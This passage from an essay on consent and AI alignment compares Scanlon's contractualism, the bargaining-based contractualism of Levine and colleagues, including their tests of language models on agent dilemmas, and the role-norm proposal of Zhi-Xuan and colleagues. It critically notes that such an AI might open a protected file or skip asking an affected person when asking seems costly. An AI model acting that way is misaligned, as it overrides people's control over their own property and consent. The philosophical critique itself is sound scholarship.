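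T. M. Scanlon argues in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for informed, unforced agreement. This test does not require predicting anyone's improved preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues apply the idea to a chatbot that can write copyrighted stories. Most users might enjoy this, but copyright holders could reasonably reject a rule that ignored their claims.

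Scanlon's test gives a plausible answer about the clinic that used a needlessly weak test. Clients could reject a principle that let clinics choose such tests, since an accurate one would cost no more and would spare 30 of them a treatment that does not suit them. The clinic's loss of 30 sales seems a weak objection. Scanlon's test also supports Malette's right to refuse blood. A doctor may find her refusal unreasonable, but patients can reasonably reject a principle that lets doctors overrule them for that reason.

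However, someone has to judge which objections are reasonable, and people with different values may disagree. By using the words "informed" and "unforced", the test also assumes the conditions that an account of consent was supposed to explain. Since the test concerns general principles, it can require a doctor to respect a patient's known wishes but cannot establish what an unknown patient wished.

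Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, propose that an AI approximate the agreement people would reach if they could bargain. When that would take too much effort, it can follow a simple rule instead. One way to define the best agreement x is to maximise the product of everyone's gains:

Δu_1(x) × Δu_2(x) × … × Δu_N(x)

Here Δu_i(x) is how much person i gains compared with what happens without cooperation. In one kind of case, a stranger offers Hank more than $1 million to stick a few plastic forks in his neighbour's lawn. Suppose the payment is $1 million, the forks cost the neighbour the equivalent of $100, and Hank can give her a share, s. The product is then:

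(1,000,000 − s) × (s − 100)

It is largest when s is $500,050, which leaves each of them $499,950 better off. But this assumes that Hank may not use the lawn unless she agrees. If he could use it without asking, he would already have the whole $1 million in the baseline, and any payment to her would make him worse off. So we can't use the calculation to decide whether Hank needs her consent, because the baseline already assumes an answer.

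Levine and colleagues tested four language models on 240 cases involving AI agents, such as whether to open a protected file when its owner cannot be reached. In half the cases, breaking a rule would benefit everyone. Models that simulated bargaining gave the expected answer almost every time, while models that applied simple rules often failed in that half. But Levine and colleagues wrote the expected answers themselves, based on mutual benefit, so the experiment shows that models can follow this reasoning but doesn't show that real owners would agree.

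The instructions also told the models to imagine bargainers with perfect information and to ignore prior assumptions about rights. Levine and colleagues require agreements to be free of deception, manipulation and coercion, so they need a separate account of manipulation. Their full objective subtracts a penalty for the resources used to reach a decision, including those used to ask people. An AI that is confident of the neighbour's answer might therefore not ask her, although she may care about being asked even when she would say yes.

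Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that AI systems should mainly aim to follow norms that suit their roles, rather than to satisfy preferences. The people a system affects should negotiate its norms. For example, a good assistant admits that it is unsure what its user wants, helps her make informed choices and does not manipulate her. It also respects other people, so it may refuse to help her harm them. Following these norms requires much less knowledge of her ideal self than Yudkowsky's proposal does. Similarly, a surgeon can follow disclosure rules without knowing what a perfect version of the patient would choose.

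But the norms still have to distinguish manipulation from acceptable ways of changing someone's values, and people have to decide who takes part in the negotiation and what makes it fair. Where no actual agreement exists, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues allow norms that people would hypothetically agree to, which brings back some of the idealization. The negotiated norms may also leave some decisions to the individual. For example, they could require an AI to contact a colleague before opening her protected file, but she would still have to give permission herself.
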